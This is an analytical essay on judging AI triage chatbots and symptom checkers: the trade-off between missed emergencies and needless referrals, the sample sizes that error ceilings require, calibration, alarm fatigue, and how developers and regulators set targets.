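Real trauma systems often miss these targets. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, studied 281,268 injured adults in Ontario, 13.2% of whom had severe injuries. Under-triage was 63.5%, because most severely injured patients went to another hospital first. Over-triage was 12.3% as a share of patients with minor injuries, which is within the limit, but 52.9% as a share of patients who arrived at a trauma centre, which exceeds it.

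The benchmark numbers don't carry over well to advice for the public, because emergencies are much rarer among the people seeking it. Suppose a service may miss at most 5% of emergencies, and at most 35% of the people it sends to emergency care may be needless referrals. The table shows how often it must be right about people without emergencies to meet both limits.

| Share with a real need | Non-emergencies it must not send |
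|---|---|
| 13.2%, as in Ontario | 92.2% |
| 5% | 97.3% |
| 1% | 99.5% |

On the Mount Sinai vignettes, the newer language models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies but also sent 12% to 28% of the other cases to emergency care, so they would fail this test by a wide margin. The 35% limit would be far too loose if it instead applied to everyone without an emergency. If 5% of users had an emergency, a service could needlessly send 332 people to emergency care for every 47 or 48 emergencies it found.

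Unlike most users of public advice, an under-triaged trauma patient is already in a hospital, where staff can notice the mistake and arrange a transfer. This is a reason to set a stricter limit on misses in public advice, though that limit would be harder to meet.

A Swiss centre studied its criteria for calling out the trauma team. A stricter rule on reduced consciousness would have avoided 28 needless call-outs but under-triaged nine more patients, a ratio of about three to one. Dropping the rule that covered all car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 call-outs but under-triaged eight more patients, a ratio of about 32 to one. If under-triaging a patient is ten times as bad as a needless call-out, the hospital should keep the consciousness rule as it is and drop the passenger rule. Developers of symptom checkers could calculate the same ratio for each warning question.

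Ontario's results also show why one test isn't enough. Under-triage fell by 15.2% when new criteria came in, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. Chatbots can change far more often than ambulance rules, and each update can move the cut-off.

### How many emergencies a ceiling needs

A ceiling is only useful if the test is large enough to detect a breach. If a tool's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it handles *n* independent emergencies without a miss is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

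Highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent emergencies, none missed | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Getting all 15 emergencies right in the 2015 vignette set isn't enough to show that a checker meets a 5% ceiling. Even a good checker that truly misses only 1% of emergencies has just a 55% chance of passing the 59-case test, which allows no misses. Allowing one miss raises the required number of emergencies to 93 for a 5% ceiling and 473 for a 1% ceiling.

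Finding 299 emergencies among real users would take about 6,000 people if 5% had an emergency and about 30,000 if 1% did. Adding emergencies to a vignette set and reweighting the results takes much less work.

Repeated answers to one vignette don't count as extra cases. ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate comes from 64 answers to four vignettes. The misses were so unevenly spread across the vignettes that, after a standard correction for clustering, the 64 answers carry about as much information as six independent ones. The same problem affects the chatbot's perfect score in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies. Its true miss rate there could be as high as 2.3% if the answers were independent, or 53% if only the four conditions count.

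In the study's *Peer Review File* (2026), the researchers report no significant effect of the patient's race on under-triage but say the data don't rule out a clinically important one. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could plausibly have been anything from half to 7.5 times those for white patients. A target applied separately to each patient group needs enough emergencies in each group.

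### Who should set the ratio?

Developers already set it, often without saying so. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that generates triage programs and keeps the ones with the best score, which is 85% overall accuracy and 15% the share of emergencies caught. The paper justifies the extra 15% by saying that under-triage is much riskier than over-triage. But a needless referral lowers only the accuracy part, while a miss lowers both parts, so the implied ratio is:

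*R* = 1 + (0.15 ÷ 0.85) / π

A miss counts as only 1.5 needless referrals if a third of the test cases are emergencies, and as 4.5 if 5% are. A formula meant to protect emergency patients can therefore give them very little extra weight, which calculating *R* would have shown.

Developers are also poorly placed to choose the ratio alone. A company may lean towards over-triage to protect itself from lawsuits, or away from it to keep users who dislike alarms. The public body that runs the emergency departments sees more of both kinds of harm, and patients should have a say because they bear most of the harm from a miss. These groups don't need to settle on an exact ratio, because at 5% prevalence any ratio between 15 and 69 would favour the 2015 pattern.

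Telling a chatbot the agreed cost ratio may not make it apply that ratio. Liu, Ding and colleagues asked four open models to label 768 women as at high or low risk of diabetes, and told them how much worse one error was than the other. Telling a model that misses are worse should push it towards "high", and telling it that false alarms are worse should push it towards "low". The labels shifted correctly in both directions in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. The two larger models passed with the original wording but failed when the researchers rephrased it.

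These are small or older models, and the task was not triage. GPT-5-mini did respond sensibly to stated costs on the Mount Sinai vignettes. Still, developers should test several wordings to check that a stated cost ratio changes the advice as intended. Liu, Ding and colleagues also recommend reporting each model's default balance between the two types of error. With no costs stated, their four models correctly identified 88% to 98% of the women with diabetes and wrongly flagged 51% to 72% of those without it.

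### One ratio for every illness?

A missed heart attack is worse than a missed wrist fracture, so a single ratio between the harms of under-triage and over-triage is too crude. To extend the threshold rule, the system can multiply the probability of each emergency the person might have by the harm of missing it, add the results, and compare the total with the expected harm of a needless referral.

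Suppose a missed case of meningitis is as bad as 200 needless referrals, and a missed wrist fracture is as bad as three. If someone has a 2% chance of meningitis, the expected harm of not referring them equals 4 needless referrals (0.02 × 200), compared with 0.98 for referring them. If someone has a 10% chance of a wrist fracture, the expected harm is 0.3 for not referring them and 0.9 for referring them. The first person should go to hospital and the second can wait for an appointment, even though the second is five times as likely to have something that needs hospital treatment.

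Setting a separate ratio for each condition requires counting errors by condition, and few tests include enough cases to do that. Among the vignettes with one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate was 87.5% for lung problems and zero for heart problems, but both rates come from very few scenarios. A practical compromise is to sort conditions into two or three groups by how quickly delay causes harm, and give each group its own ratio.

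### When the probabilities are wrong

The threshold rule assumes that two of every 100 people given a 2% risk have an emergency. If a missed emergency counts as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, the threshold is about 2%, so a model that estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 3% will keep people at home who should go to hospital. Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian cancer model also underestimated risk, with 23% more cancers occurring than it predicted.

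One remedy is to ignore the model's stated probabilities and use only the order in which it ranks people. Evaluators then choose the cut-off that gives the lowest total cost on cases with known outcomes. For the ovarian model, at a cost ratio of nine to one, the theoretical threshold was 10%, but a cut-off of 6% gave the lowest cost. Another remedy is to correct the probabilities with a simple statistical adjustment and then apply the theoretical threshold.

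Both remedies need a lot of outcome data from people like the tool's real users, because the important thresholds are so low. Among 1,000 people to whom a model assigns a 1% risk of an emergency, about ten will have one if the model is right and about 20 if the true risk is 2%. Chance makes those two results hard to tell apart, yet at a cost ratio of 75 to 1, people with a 1% risk should stay at home and people with a 2% risk should go to hospital.

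### Alarms that people stop heeding

People who have made several unnecessary trips on a cautious tool's advice may lose trust in it and ignore its next warning. If 5% of users needed emergency care, one in seven of the 2015 checkers' emergency referrals would be justified, compared with more than one in four for the 2020 checkers.

If people with and without emergencies are equally likely to ignore the advice, the best threshold doesn't change, because the benefits and harms of each referral shrink in the same proportion. The threshold does change if more cautious advice makes people less willing to go. Suppose 70% of users follow emergency advice from a tool with the 2020 pattern, and 10% of those not told to go to hospital go anyway. Then 44% of people with emergencies reach emergency care promptly. A tool with the 2015 pattern identifies many more emergencies, but it loses that advantage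 if its frequent alarms cut compliance from 70% to 53%.

Whether that happens is unknown, because the compliance studies mostly asked people about a single piece of advice rather than repeated alarms. Developers with regular users could measure it by tracking whether people follow emergency advice less often after an earlier alarm proved unnecessary. Until they do, the possible loss of trust is a reason to improve a tool's ability to distinguish emergencies from less urgent cases, but a weak reason to accept more missed emergencies.

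### Credit for questions and safety-net advice

A chatbot that asks a good question before advising should not score worse than one that guesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found conditional advice in 34 of 48 free-text answers to the four emergency vignettes, and a one-message test can't show whether such advice would have led the patient to the right place. A test with scripted replies to the chatbot's questions would avoid this problem by scoring only the final advice.

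Asking questions also has a drawback, because some people leave before the end. In the comparison of Symptomate's two versions, 46% of people who started the chat never reached the advice. A test could account for this by also scoring what the chatbot has said by the time a typical user leaves. A warning about chest pain is less useful after six questions than at the start, because fewer people will see it.

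Safety-net advice lowers the harm of a miss if it brings people back in time. If it prevented half of that harm, a ratio of 50 to 1 would become 25 to 1, and the threshold for sending someone to hospital would rise from 2.0% to 3.8%. Developers should count this reduction only if they have evidence that people notice the warning signs and act on them. Otherwise, adding a standard line to every answer would raise a tool's score without protecting anyone.

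### What developers and regulators ask for

HealthBench is OpenAI's main public test in this area. According to The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic conversations, and an AI model scores the answers against about 48,000 criteria. One of its seven themes is emergency referrals. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that this theme counts both failing to escalate and escalating unnecessarily as mistakes. Counting both is right, but a combined score hides how many mistakes of each kind a model made, so nobody can weight the two kinds by their own ratio.

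OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It reports that doctors found fewer missed red flags and missed referrals in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other doctors. It gives no rates of under-triage or over-triage, and fewer missed red flags could result from better judgement or from sending more people to hospital.

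If one in 1,000 of those weekly users had an emergency, each percentage point added to the miss rate would mean 2,300 more missed emergencies a week. A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study argued that people in emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that rare failures can still add up to real harm when so many people use a tool.

Other developers set their own pass marks. Gabriel and Olawuyi of Iyawo Health, which runs a triage system in Nigerian health centres, consider a model fit for use if its average cost is below 1.5. The SCARF framework sets no limits on either type of error. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want evaluators to test several wordings and answer formats, and to report the direction of errors as well as accuracy. In one trial run, they added an instruction to consider a condition's seriousness separately from its urgency,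 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, the highest accuracy in their paper. A test result therefore applies to a product only if the product runs with the same instructions.

Regulators mostly control the process rather than set error targets. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts medical software into risk classes, partly by how much harm a wrong decision could do, and higher-risk classes get closer outside review. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 principles on transparency for machine-learning devices call for clear information about how the devices perform. Neither sets a maximum miss rate for triage advice. Whether such rules apply to a chatbot depends largely on the purpose its maker declares, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

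A regulator could help without choosing a cost ratio by requiring each developer to publish the number of independent emergencies tested, the number missed, and the share of other cases sent to emergency care. Developers would have to update these figures whenever the product changes. Health services could then apply their own costs and share of emergencies, and patients' groups could challenge them.
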